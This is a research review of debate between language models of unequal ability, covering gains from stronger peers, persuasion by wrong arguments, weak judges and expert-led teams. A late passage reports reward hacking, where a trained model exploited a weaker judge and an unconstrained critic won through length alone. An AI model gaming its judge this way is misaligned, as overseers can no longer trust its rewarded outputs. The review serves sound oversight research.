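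The case for including receptivity therefore depends heavily on Llama-1B, which answered only 100 questions in a single run. In the earlier paper, Nilayam and colleagues ran the same pairing three times on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, and Llama-1B gained about 4.6 points, close to the 5.0 in the small sample. If Gemma-2B's lead was also similar, the gap alone would have predicted a gain of about 18 points. Qwen-7B's small gain from Qwen-72B also fits the product better than the gap alone. Receptivity probably matters, at least for very weak receivers.

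### How much of the relation is arithmetic?

The close fit is less surprising than it looks, because the relation is partly built into the definitions. Let S be the share of questions that only the peer gets right at first, and T the share that only the receiver gets right. The gap is then S − T. If the receiver accepts a fraction ρ of the peer's corrections and gives up a fraction η of its own right answers when the peer is wrong, its accuracy changes on these questions by

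Sρ − Tη

If the receiver is rarely right when the peer is wrong, T is close to zero and the change is roughly the gap times receptivity. Llama-70B paired with GPT-OSS-120B came close to this case. GPT-OSS-120B was right and Llama wrong on 38.1% of questions, while the reverse was true on only 2.0%. Llama adopted the correct answer on 71.0% of the questions where only GPT-OSS-120B was right, which accounts for 27.0 of the 28.2 points it gained.

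The same relation holds if the receiver follows its peer equally often whether the peer is right or wrong, since ρ and η are then equal and the change is ρ(S − T). Llama-8B behaved roughly like this with Qwen-7B. It accepted 78.5% of the corrections but also gave up 84.2% of its right answers when Qwen was wrong, so it showed no sign of telling good advice from bad on the questions where they differed. It still gained, because Qwen alone was right on 8.0% of questions and Llama alone on about 3.1%.

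Nilayam and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions overlap in this way and that they calculated receptivity and the gain from the same revised answers. Their stronger evidence is that Qwen-7B's receptivity changed little between two peers, although the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 10.

The nine pairings also overlap. GPT-OSS-120B is the peer in three of them, and six use the same 262 problems. A single extreme result doesn't explain the fit, since the product still accounts for about 97% of the variation without Llama-70B. But all nine pairings are on mathematics, where a receiver can often check a peer's solution, so the constant may well be different for other kinds of question.

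### Can a weaker peer help?

Nilayam and colleagues tested one pairing outside mathematics, on 300 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark that requires combining several facts. Gemma-3-12B was the receiver, and its peer was Qwen-7B, which was 10.8 points less accurate. Gemma accepted 62.5% of Qwen's corrections, but its accuracy rose by only 1.17 points.

Qwen's presence raised Gemma's recovery rate by 9.67 points and its corruption rate by 9.25 points. Gemma started with slightly more wrong answers than right ones, so these two changes nearly cancelled. The estimate of the net change comes from a single run, and its confidence interval extends from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 5.0, so a useful benefit is still possible.

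Only Qwen was right on 10.7% of the questions, and only Gemma on 21.8%. If Gemma had followed Qwen equally often in both situations, it would have lost about 7 points. It broke even because it gave up only 23.7% of its right answers when Qwen was wrong. This supports Nilayam and colleagues' conclusion that receptivity can't replace a positive gap, but it also shows that selectivity can. A receiver gains from a weaker peer whenever Sρ exceeds Tη, which requires it to accept good corrections much more readily than bad ones.

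This may help explain a result on causal reasoning in *CRAwDAD* (2025), where debate with the weaker DeepSeek-R1 improved the stronger Qwen3's answers. Qwen3 may have picked out DeepSeek-R1's good points, but it may also have improved just by thinking again. DeepSeek-R1 improved as well, though not to Qwen3's level.

### Does receptivity depend on the gap?

Nilayam and colleagues found no significant relationship between receptivity and the gap in the original nine pairings (a correlation of 0.25). In the table, however, receptivity averaged 66% when the peer was stronger and 28% when it was weaker. Without Llama-1B, the correlation rises to 0.55 but is still not significant. Gemma was an exception, with high receptivity to the weaker Qwen on MuSiQue. Nine pairings are too few to show whether receivers respond to a peer's ability.

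Receptivity also showed no sign of falling as the receiver's own accuracy rose, whereas Hussain and Nielbo found that it fell with scripted peers. GPT-4.1, which solved 75.9% of the hard maths problems, accepted 83% of the corrections from each of its stronger peers. Llama-1B solved 37.7% of much easier problems and accepted 18% of corrections.

The two kinds of experiment measure receptivity on different questions. A scripted peer can give the right answer to every question the receiver got wrong, however difficult, while a live peer corrects only the questions it could answer, which tend to be easier. A live peer also shows its reasoning, which a capable receiver may be able to check but Llama-1B could not. This would raise receptivity among strong models and could hide the decline seen with scripted peers.

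Qu and colleagues found with scripted peers that models were easier to mislead than to correct. But in eight of the nine original pairings here, receivers accepted an honest peer's corrections more often than they gave up right answers when the same peer defended an error. Llama-1B was again the exception. The findings don't contradict each other, because seeing one peer's full solution is very different from seeing six peers state only an answer.

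### When the strong peer defends a wrong answer

A strong peer's influence is dangerous when the peer argues for the wrong answer. The earlier paper by Nilayam and colleagues shows how this affects the receivers by the end of the debate.

| Receivers | Peer | Accuracy among copies (%) | With an honest peer (%) | With a peer defending errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | GPT-OSS-120B | 41.8 | 71.1 | 21.8 |
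| GPT-4.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | 74.8 | 81.4 | 74.5 |
| Llama-1B | Gemma-2B | 40.1 | 43.7 | 33.2 |

Llama-70B ended 20 points below the accuracy it reached among its own copies, while GPT-4.1 lost only the benefit of having an honest peer. These results agree with the later paper but don't independently confirm it, because that paper includes the same three pairings.

The later experiment added Qwen-7B, paired with GPT-OSS-120B. By the last round, Qwen-7B's accuracy was 21.4 points above the same-model group's when GPT-OSS-120B was honest and 6.2 points below it when GPT-OSS-120B defended errors. Across the original pairings, Nilayam and colleagues found that peers defending errors raised corruption in the first exchange by 10.2 points if they were stronger than the receiver and by 0.4 points if they were weaker.

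A peer's strength only partly explains how often a model gives up its right answers. Qwen-72B abandoned only 2.3% of its right answers when it disagreed with GPT-OSS-120B, even though GPT-OSS-120B scored 14.7 points higher. A weaker peer can also lower a model's score over several rounds. On MuSiQue, a Qwen-7B that defended wrong answers had little effect on Gemma at first but had lowered its score by 4.5 points by the end.

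Whether to add a strong peer then depends on how far the user can trust it. In the earlier paper, Nilayam and colleagues calculated how likely a peer would have to be to defend errors before adding it did more harm than good. They put this at 98% for Llama-70B, 88% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Llama-1B. But they based it on the share of changed answers that ended up wrong, which was already 89% among Llama-70B's own copies and had little room to rise. Final accuracy gives a different threshold:

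gain from an honest peer / (gain from an honest peer + loss from a peer defending errors)

Calculated from the table, this is about 59% for Llama-70B, 96% for GPT-4.1 and 34% for Llama-1B. An untrusted peer looks much less attractive for the two Llama models by this measure.

An honest strong peer may also protect a group that already has a bad member. The earlier paper looked at questions that both honest members had answered correctly at first. When a third Llama-70B defended wrong answers, at least one of two honest Llamas ended up wrong on 30.8% of these questions. Replacing one of the honest Llamas with GPT-OSS-120B reduced this to 6.1%. Some of that drop must come from counting GPT-OSS-120B's own answers in place of a Llama's, because it is much more accurate. On MuSiQue, where only the remaining Gemma's answers counted, an honest Qwen-7B helped by 5.0 points at first but had no clear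 effect by the last round.

### Is debate worth the cost?

Someone who can use the stronger model in a debate can also use it alone. For the nine pairings where the peer was stronger, Nilayam and colleagues compared debate with a single call to the peer. Debate used 41 to 87 times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write), with a median of 62. Even in its best round, the group's majority answer was more accurate than the single call in only three of the nine pairings.

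A debate with three models and five rounds of answers makes 15 calls, but most of them also require reading earlier responses. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi estimates the number of separate answers that would use the same number of tokens as a debate between K models over T rounds:

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the share of a single call's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With three models and five rounds, this comes to 15 + 24r answers, or at most 39. If the models reread the whole discussion every time, it becomes 15 + 90r, or at most 105. The measured median of 62 is within this second range, although differences in the length of the models' answers also affect the median.

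A small model's tokens may cost much less than a large model's, so token counts alone don't show how much money a debate takes. But the debate calls the stronger peer five times. Stopping after the first exchange would save most of the cost and keep most of the benefit. In the complete debates with GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-70B had reached 70.7% after the first exchange and never exceeded 72.1%.

Nilayam and colleagues also compared groups with their peers over all five rounds, for pairings with enough data. A group counts as correct if at least two of its members are right, and each figure is the highest from any round.

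| Peer | Receivers | Group (%) | Peer inside the group (%) | Peer outside the group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Llama-70B | 72.8 | 80.4 | 81.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-4.1 | 81.4 | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-4.1 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.7 | 82.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2B | Llama-1B | 48.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 |

None of the five groups beat its peer's best score inside the group. This is a demanding comparison because the peer may also have improved during the debate. Three groups did beat the peer's best score outside the group. In one of these, however, GPT-4.1 was the weaker model, and Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 81.6% without it. The advantage over the stronger model was therefore about one point or less in all three groups, which is too small to justify running the debate.

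The stronger model can also lose accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 80.4% to 77.3% by the last round when grouped with two copies of Llama-70B. On the sample of 100 questions, Gemma-2B fell from 61% to 49% when grouped with two copies of Llama-1B.

*When Order Matters* gives a more favourable result. Each debate combined two copies of a weak model with one strong model, across ten pairings and four multiple-choice benchmarks. Alone, the weak models averaged 41.3% and the strong ones 62.3%. The groups averaged 66.4% when the strong model spoke last and 68.8% when it spoke first. A correct majority needs at least one weak copy to be right, so the weak models must have improved a great deal.

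These groups also beat their strongest member by 4 to 6 points, so the limit that Nilayam and colleagues observed isn't universal. But the strong model answered once alone and four times in the debate, and there was no reflection control, so the extra attempts may explain some of the gain. Group accuracy also rose by 0.37 points for each point of capability gap when the strong model spoke last, probably in part because a larger gap often means a better strong model.

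Methods that use less computation also matched or beat debate in other comparisons. Ferreira and colleagues found that same-model debate used 3.4 times as many tokens and took 1.6 times as long as a vote among an equal number of separate answers, with no gain in accuracy. The models wrote almost the same amount in both cases, so nearly all the extra tokens came from reading one another's responses. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's test on difficult exam questions, one copy of Qwen2.5-7B told to work carefully and check its answer scored 66.7% using 619 tokens, while debate scored 60.7% using 17,401.

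Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies of debate and other multi-model systems. In 74% of 474 comparisons, the system did no better than a vote among separate answers or a single model with a similar budget. On average, it scored 4.2 points lower. The nine studies aren't a representative sample of the research, because six of them aimed to scrutinise such systems, but together they cover many more models and tasks than any single experiment here.

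Using the stronger model alone requires knowing which one it is, and the larger model is not always the stronger one. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), models checked 300 claims against the same evidence. A 9-billion-parameter model was right on 186 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on 156. The larger model declined to decide far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide.

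Measuring the gap and receptivity requires a small set of questions with known answers, which would also show which model is stronger. Users who have such a set can usually pick the stronger model and skip the debate. Debate makes more sense when no such set exists, or when usage limits mean the stronger model can advise weaker models only occasionally.

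## Does the weaker model follow the reasoning or copy the answer?

The weaker model does some of both. A peer's reasoning usually influences a model more than a bare answer does. But in the test that best separates following from copying, reading the reasoning made a model more willing to change its answer without making it better at choosing when to change.

The difference matters because a model that only copies its peer's answers can't do better than the peer. Suppose a model gets 55 of 100 questions right, its peer gets 65, and they are both right on 40. If the model copies every answer, it gets 65. If it could check the arguments well enough to pick the right side of every disagreement, it would avoid 15 of the peer's mistakes and get 80.

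A weaker model that copies a peer's correct answer and one that checks it give the same final answer. To tell them apart, researchers have interrupted models partway through a revision, removed parts of the peer's message, or given models unfinished work.

### Answers that models settle before writing

Batra's team looked at revisions in which a model changed its answer. They went back to the point where the model had read its peers' responses but had written nothing itself, and made it answer immediately. If this forced answer matched the one the model eventually gave, the team counted the change as already settled.

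| Model | Settled before writing, debate (%) | Settled before writing, reflection control (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4 | 22.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4 | 35.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5 | 12.6 |

Some questions produce more changes than others, so the researchers also compared debate and reflection on the same questions. The average difference was 40.9 percentage points for Qwen, 15.6 for Llama and 35.9 for Gemma.

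They ran two further checks on Qwen. In one, they replaced the model's own reasoning with a neutral sentence repeated to the same length, and the result changed by 2.5 points, within the margin of error. In the other, they inserted reasoning that Qwen had written for a different question in the same subject, and the gap between debate and reflection fell from 43.0 points to 4.6. So not all text that looks like reasoning produces the effect. The second check also suggests that the early answer is a leaning that other text can still change.

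An answer that a model settles before writing may still depend on its peers' arguments, because the model processes those arguments as it reads them. The reflection control gives the model no new argument to read, so a model that changes its answer there may do so by working something out as it writes, which an early forced answer would miss. The experiment does show that, after reading its peers' arguments, a model often decides on its answer before it writes its explanation. A transcript in which a model appears to check a peer's work is therefore weak evidence that the check determined the answer.

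### What moves a model in a peer's message

Batra and colleagues then showed models either their peers' final answers alone or their peers' reasoning with the final-answer line removed. They measured how probable the peer's answer was relative to the model's previous answer. For Qwen, seeing only the answers multiplied this ratio by about 1.8, and seeing only the reasoning multiplied it by about 3.7. On the logarithmic scale the researchers used, these effects are 0.59 and 1.31, so reasoning accounted for 69% of their sum. The share was 60% for Gemma. For Llama, it was 66% on questions about values.

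Reasoning without its last line will often still reveal which answer it supports, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate an argument from its conclusion. On Qwen, however, the two effects were additive, so stating the answer explicitly had the same effect with or without the reasoning.

The apparent author of a message also affected the model's answer. Labelling a peer's response as the model's own earlier opinion, without changing the response's wording, raised the ratio in favour of that response's answer by a factor of 2.1 for Qwen, 3.0 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma. Moving the response to another place in the prompt had almost no effect.

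In another test, a short description introduced the peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the ratio by 1.8 on Qwen, 2.4 on Llama and 6.7 on Gemma. Changing the status from ordinary to professor multiplied it by 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2 respectively. In all three models, a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. It is reasonable for a model that can't check an argument to trust a peer with a good record, but these models couldn't check the record either.

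Every debating group was made up of copies of one model, so each receiver read arguments similar to those it could have written. A stronger peer might give clearer reasons, or reasons that a weaker receiver can't follow. The share of influence that comes from reasoning could rise or fall, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for groups of unequal ability. The result on track records is more likely to hold in such groups, because it depends on what the receiver reads about its peer, not on how the peer reasons. If it does hold, telling a weak model its peer's true accuracy could help it, though an inflated record could mislead it.

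### Does reading the reasoning make a model more selective?

Hao and colleagues compared how copies of GPT-4o changed their answers after reflecting alone, after seeing only their peers' answers, and after seeing those answers with the reasoning. There were 5,200 cases, each consisting of one copy's answer to one disputed question. The table sorts the changes by the least information that produced them. The rows for peers count only switches to an answer that a peer had given.

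| What the change required | Cases | Share of all cases (%) | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection alone | 1,923 | 37.0 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Peers' bare answers | 960 | 18.5 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Peers' reasoning | 487 | 9.4 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

The copy kept its answer throughout in about a third of cases, and 143 cases fitted none of these patterns. Two thirds of the switches that required peers needed only their bare answers, so the copy had no argument to follow.

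The switches that happened only when the copy saw reasoning introduced 166 errors and corrected 146. Yet individual accuracy was 45.9% with reasoning and 44.5% with bare answers, a difference of about 72 right answers. The benefit must therefore have come from the other cases, mostly those in which the copy had already changed its answer when it reflected or saw bare answers. Reasoning seems to have helped only the copies that were unsure of their answers.

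A fairer test of selectivity compares how often copies adopt right and wrong answers that have equal support. Hao and colleagues did this for copies that had kept their answer when reflecting alone. When copies saw only their peers' answers, mistaken copies with at least one correct peer adopted the right answer 33.1% of the time, while correct copies adopted a wrong one 24.4% of the time. When they also saw the reasoning, the rates were 40.4% and 32.1%, so the gap stayed at eight or nine points. GPT-4o favoured right answers about as much without an argument to check as with one, presumably because it already knew something about the question.

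The number of peers who were right had a much larger effect. For each of 250 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, Hao and colleagues showed it four peers' answers without reasoning. It gave the right answer 5.6% of the time when none of the four was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were.

### Empty arguments and wrong ones

If models checked arguments well, adding an argument with no content to an answer would make them no more likely to adopt it, and adding a wrong argument might make them less likely to. Hao and colleagues tested this with 500 cases in which a model had a correct answer in front of it and one scripted peer gave a wrong one. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

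| Peer's message | GPT-4o (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (%) | Qwen3-Plus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Wrong answer, asserted to be correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| General remarks that don't address the problem | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

The researchers chose cases that had already misled GPT-4o, so its high rates are a poor guide to ordinary debates and can't be fairly compared with the other two models' rates. The differences within each column are more useful. DeepSeek followed the peer less often when the message contained only general remarks, which suggests that it detected their lack of substance. GPT-4o followed the peer more often when given such messages, although that increase shrank to about two points in two other versions of the test.

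A plausible wrong argument was the most persuasive message for all three models. It was also the longest, which may explain part of the effect. But even DeepSeek, which was not swayed by the empty remarks, followed the wrong argument nearly twice as often as the bare wrong answer, so a model can respond to an argument's content without detecting its error.

### A stronger model that starts the work

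These experiments all used equal or scripted peers. When the peers are unequal, a useful test is to give the weaker model something from the stronger one that contains no answer to copy. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) did this with mazes. Two models each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The models had to agree on every move. Their score was the share of the distance to the goal that their route covered, so a score of 1 means they reached it.

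When OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini worked together on a maze, they scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. o3 could not give a solution in its opening message because it had seen only half of the maze. In one example, it defined a coordinate system, stated where the route began and asked for the missing squares. GPT-4.1-mini's opening explained the map's symbols but set up no way of referring to positions.

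Davidson and colleagues then replaced o3 with a second GPT-4.1-mini after the first exchange. A single message from o3 raised the score substantially above that of two GPT-4.1-minis working alone, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite benefited too. Bringing in o3 later helped two weak models less the longer they had already been talking. One reason may be that models imitate each other's style. When GPT-4.1-mini spoke first, o3 partly adopted its style and planned a few steps at a time without first establishing the whole map.

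So a weaker model can benefit from a stronger one's method as well as its answers. But whichever model speaks first seems to influence the other, and a weak model's poor start can hold back a strong one. In the maze, unlike in a debate, each model also needs information that only the other has.

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of maze to study what models should send when they can't share everything. It also gives a simple mathematical case in which sending only answers fails. Alice and Bob must choose between options A and B. Alice's first clue makes A 70% likely to be right. Bob's clue lowers this to 55%. Alice has another clue that she can interpret only once she knows Bob's, and it lowers the probability to 45%, so B is the better choice.

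If they exchange probabilities, Alice sends 70% and Bob sends 55%. Alice can work out Bob's clue from the difference, so she reaches 45% and chooses B. If they exchange only their preferred options, both send A, since Bob still thinks A is slightly more likely. Bob would also have sent A if his clue had raised his estimate to 85%, so Alice learns nothing from his message and stays with A. Across all possible clues in this example, the pair makes the worse choice a quarter of the time.

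Probabilities help only if they are calibrated, meaning that options given a 70% chance are right about 70% of the time. When Shi and colleagues asked language models to state probabilities in the maze task, the results were often no better than when the models gave only their moves. Correcting the probabilities for each model's biases consistently improved the results. Similarly, if a peer sounds equally sure of everything, its confidence would not help a weaker model judge which of its answers to trust.

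### Can a model continue another model's reasoning?

Li and Goyal (2025) tested this more directly in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, using 15 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten models, they chose problems that the model solved at most once in eight attempts. They then placed the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's correct reasoning at the start of the weaker model's thinking and let it continue.

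On the maths problems that were this hard for all ten, no model solved more than 9.2%. Models solved an average of 26.7% of the problems in their own hard maths sets, but this overstates how well they used the help. On average, 18.6% of the partial texts already contained the answer, and the models could sometimes solve some of these problems alone. Li and Goyal found that models often failed to recognise a correct answer in the text and went on to a wrong one, so they were not simply copying. Scores on coding problems were higher, but most of the partial texts for those problems already contained the answer.

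This looks very different from the large gains that weaker models made in the debates by Nilayam and colleagues, where they read complete solutions, often to problems closer to their own level. It seems much easier for a weak model to accept a finished solution than to complete an unfinished one. That could be because it copies, but checking a finished solution is also easier than finding the missing half, so the contrast doesn't show whether the model copies the answer or follows the reasoning.

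Li and Goyal also tested whether models can recover from unhelpful reasoning. They interrupted a model on a problem it could solve, inserted the beginning of its own reasoning about an unrelated problem, and let it continue. On maths problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts, an average of 74.9% of the continuations still reached the right answer. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the models at maths, recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4%.

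The evidence is thin for their conclusion that stronger models are often more fragile. Across the published results, the correlation between benchmark score and recovery is about −0.2 for maths and −0.4 for coding, and neither is statistically significant with so few models. It is safer to conclude that benchmark scores don't predict recovery.

The inserted text was also off-topic rather than a wrong argument about the same problem, so the test measures whether a model can return to its task, not whether it can judge a peer's argument. The text appeared as part of the model's own thinking, so it probably influenced the model more than a peer's message would have.

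Small models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's correct solutions recovered less often than those trained on solutions from two other models, despite similar benchmark scores. Reinforcement learning then raised their recovery by 15 to 29 points and closed the gap.

### Weaker judges of stronger debaters

The older kind of debate, held before a judge, also raises the question of whether a weaker listener can check what it hears. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes two early results from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges when the debaters could see evidence hidden from the judge, while Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit when the judge could see everything.

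Newer experiments also give mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, with one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. Each judge chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

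| Judge | Right before debate (%) | Right after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma-3-4B's loss were statistically significant. After the debate, Gemma-3-4B did no better than chance, so skilled arguments on both sides seem to have outweighed what it knew. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) compared seven judge models and also found a problem with the weakest. Mistral-7B couldn't tell the four debaters apart, while the other six models ranked them in the same order.

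In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. But the judges had more room to improve than the models did, because they began with far less knowledge of the answers.

Elasky and colleagues used a different arrangement, in which a strong model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem and a copy of that model acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was right. They compared this judge with one that heard only the proposer defend its answer. They scored judges with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for recognising right and wrong answers. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

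| Debaters and judge | Capability gap (points) | Change in judge's score with a critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic (%) | Judge checked, with critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 8.5 | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.7 | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 8.7 | +1.4 | 82 | 31 |
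| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 13.2 | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the results, since it was almost the same in the first and fourth pairings. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats its criticism as a claim to check. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judges often just summarised the criticism.

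The data can't show that checking is necessary, because in each of the five pairings the two conditions either both held or both failed. Judges in the three successful pairings ended within three points of their critic's own score, as they would have if they had copied its verdict. Copying would also have produced no gain where the critic was no better than the judge. The case for checking therefore rests on what the judges wrote, but the timing experiments by Batra and colleagues show that a model can write its reasoning after it has settled on an answer.

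Training puts more pressure on a weak judge, because the debaters can learn what persuades it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%.

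The critic helped only because Kenton and colleagues limited the length of its criticisms. In early runs without a limit, it learned to write much longer ones and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a real mistake.

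## Why do groups fall short when one member knows best?

Groups can fall short because members treat the best-informed answer as one opinion among several and settle somewhere in the middle. Small models did this when they ranked lists of items, even after researchers told them whom to trust. But on ordinary benchmark questions, most teams did about as well as their best member.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of four models that talked freely. Each model first answered alone. The models then shared their answers and held four rounds of discussion, speaking in a random order each round. Finally, each model gave its own answer, and a majority vote decided the team's answer, with ties broken at random.

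### Finding the expert and using the expert

A team may not know which member is the expert, or it may know and still not follow that member. To separate these two failures, Pappu and colleagues ran teams with and without naming the expert, and also tested the expert alone. On a task scored by its errors, the team's excess error then splits into two parts:

(error with expert unnamed − error with expert named) + (error with expert named − expert's error alone)

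Suppose an expert working alone has an error of 20, while the expert's team has an error of 30 when nobody says who the expert is and 28 when somebody does. Without being told, the team's error is ten points higher than the expert's. Two of those points come from not knowing whom to trust, and the other eight come from failing to use that knowledge once the team has it.

The researchers used three tasks from organisational psychology. In NASA Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, the team ranks 15 items by their importance for survival. In Student Body President, it ranks four candidates, but the information that all members share supports the wrong order. A ranking's error is the total distance between each item's place and its correct place, so an item in third place that belongs in first adds two. A random order has an average error of about 75 for 15 items and 5 for four candidates.

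All the members were copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-4o-mini. The expert was a member given extra information, such as specialists' reasoning about each survival item. These tasks therefore test a gap in knowledge rather than in general ability.

| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert unnamed | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
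| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

On Lost at Sea, the team's error averaged 55.6% above the expert's when the expert was unnamed and 58.6% above it when the expert was named. The standard errors are about 8 and 12 points, so naming the expert made no detectable difference. The same was true on the Moon task. Yet the instructions told every member to start from the expert's ranking, change it only for a specific reason and avoid averaging.

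Four experts together did about as well as one alone, so discussion itself did not add much error. Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams fall short mainly because they don't use expertise, rather than because they can't find it. That conclusion fits the two survival tasks better than Student Body President, where naming the expert removed 44% of the excess error. When the expert wasn't named, teams on that task did worse than a random ranking would, presumably because the shared information misled them.

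In another version of that task, the researchers divided the hidden information among the members. When they told the team which member had which information, its error was 17.3% above that of a single model with all the information, a difference no larger than its standard error. Models may accept a new fact about a candidate more readily than another member's judgement about a list they can already rank themselves.

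### Meeting in the middle

In one discussion of the Moon task, the expert refused to move a portable heating unit up the list, explaining that the crew would be on the sunlit side and that their spacesuits controlled temperature. Another member agreed that these were valid points, then proposed eighth place as a compromise.

If all members have equal weight and everyone but the expert agrees, averaging moves the group half of the way towards the expert's view in a team of two, a quarter in a team of four and an eighth in a team of eight. In line with this, Pappu and colleagues found that excess error grew with team size on all three tasks. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.59, so size explained about 10% to 35% of the variation.

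The final vote could produce some of this effect even if no member compromised. In a team of two, the random tie-break picks the expert's answer half the time when the members disagree, but in a team of eight, the other seven can outvote the expert. Each team had only one expert, so the larger teams had a smaller share of informed members. The result shows that uninformed members dilute an expert's influence, but not that a large team of experts would do badly.

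Averaging can also be sensible. Suppose the expert's estimates have a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 and those of three other members have a typical error of s, independent of the expert's. If the three also err independently of one another, the variance of the team's average is

(1 + 3s²) / 16

This is below the expert's variance of 1 if s is less than about 2.2. If the other three all make the same error, the variance becomes (1 + 9s²) / 16, which is below 1 only if s is less than about 1.3. Equal weighting is therefore riskiest when the less-informed members share their mistakes, as copies of one model probably do.

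### Deference and compromise in the transcripts

Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label each turn in about 30 discussions per task, all with a named expert. Two people checked 50 discussions and agreed with 94% of the labels. The table shows the correlation between each behaviour and excess error, so a negative value means the behaviour was associated with better results.

| Behaviour | Moon Survival | Lost at Sea | Student Body President |
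|---|---|---|---|
| Another member defers to the expert | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| Another member proposes a compromise | +0.55 | +0.18 | +0.69 |
| The expert keeps its position | −0.27 | +0.20 | −0.57 |
| The expert gives ground | +0.58 | +0.16 | +0.61 |

Compromise went with worse results and deference with better ones on two tasks. None of the Lost at Sea correlations was statistically significant.

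These correlations can't show that compromise caused the errors. The expert's ranking is usually close to the correct one, so a team that moves away from it for any reason will usually score worse. Teams that disagreed more at the start would also have had more to compromise about and more errors to fix. Each task combined results from three kinds of team, so the correlation could also arise if one model compromises more often and, for some unrelated reason, ranks items worse.

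Changing the instructions provides better evidence. On the Moon task, an automatic prompt optimiser wrote a much stricter message telling members that the safest strategy was to copy the expert's ranking exactly. The team's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, closing two thirds of the gap to the expert's own 13.6. Pappu and colleagues emphasise the remaining third and conclude that wording isn't the bottleneck. But the models could evidently defer much more when the instructions were strict enough, although a team that only copies has little reason to hold a discussion.

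### Do human groups do better?

Pappu and colleagues say that human teams, unlike the teams in their study, reliably match an expert's performance once the members know who the expert is. Research on human groups is more mixed.

In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014) gave the Moon task to 79 groups of students. Nobody told the groups who their best member was, but on average they scored almost the same as that member, though individual groups varied widely (standard deviation 9.6 points). Groups that could choose any way of deciding did 2.5 points worse than their best member on average. Groups that first read about ants following the most successful forager, then devised their own rule, did 3.1 points better than their best member.

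On a similar task about surviving a plane crash in winter, 48 other groups fell 5.5 points short of their best member and did no better than their average member. Neither set of results is directly comparable with the model teams' results, because the best student was only the highest scorer in the group, while the expert model had information that its teammates lacked.

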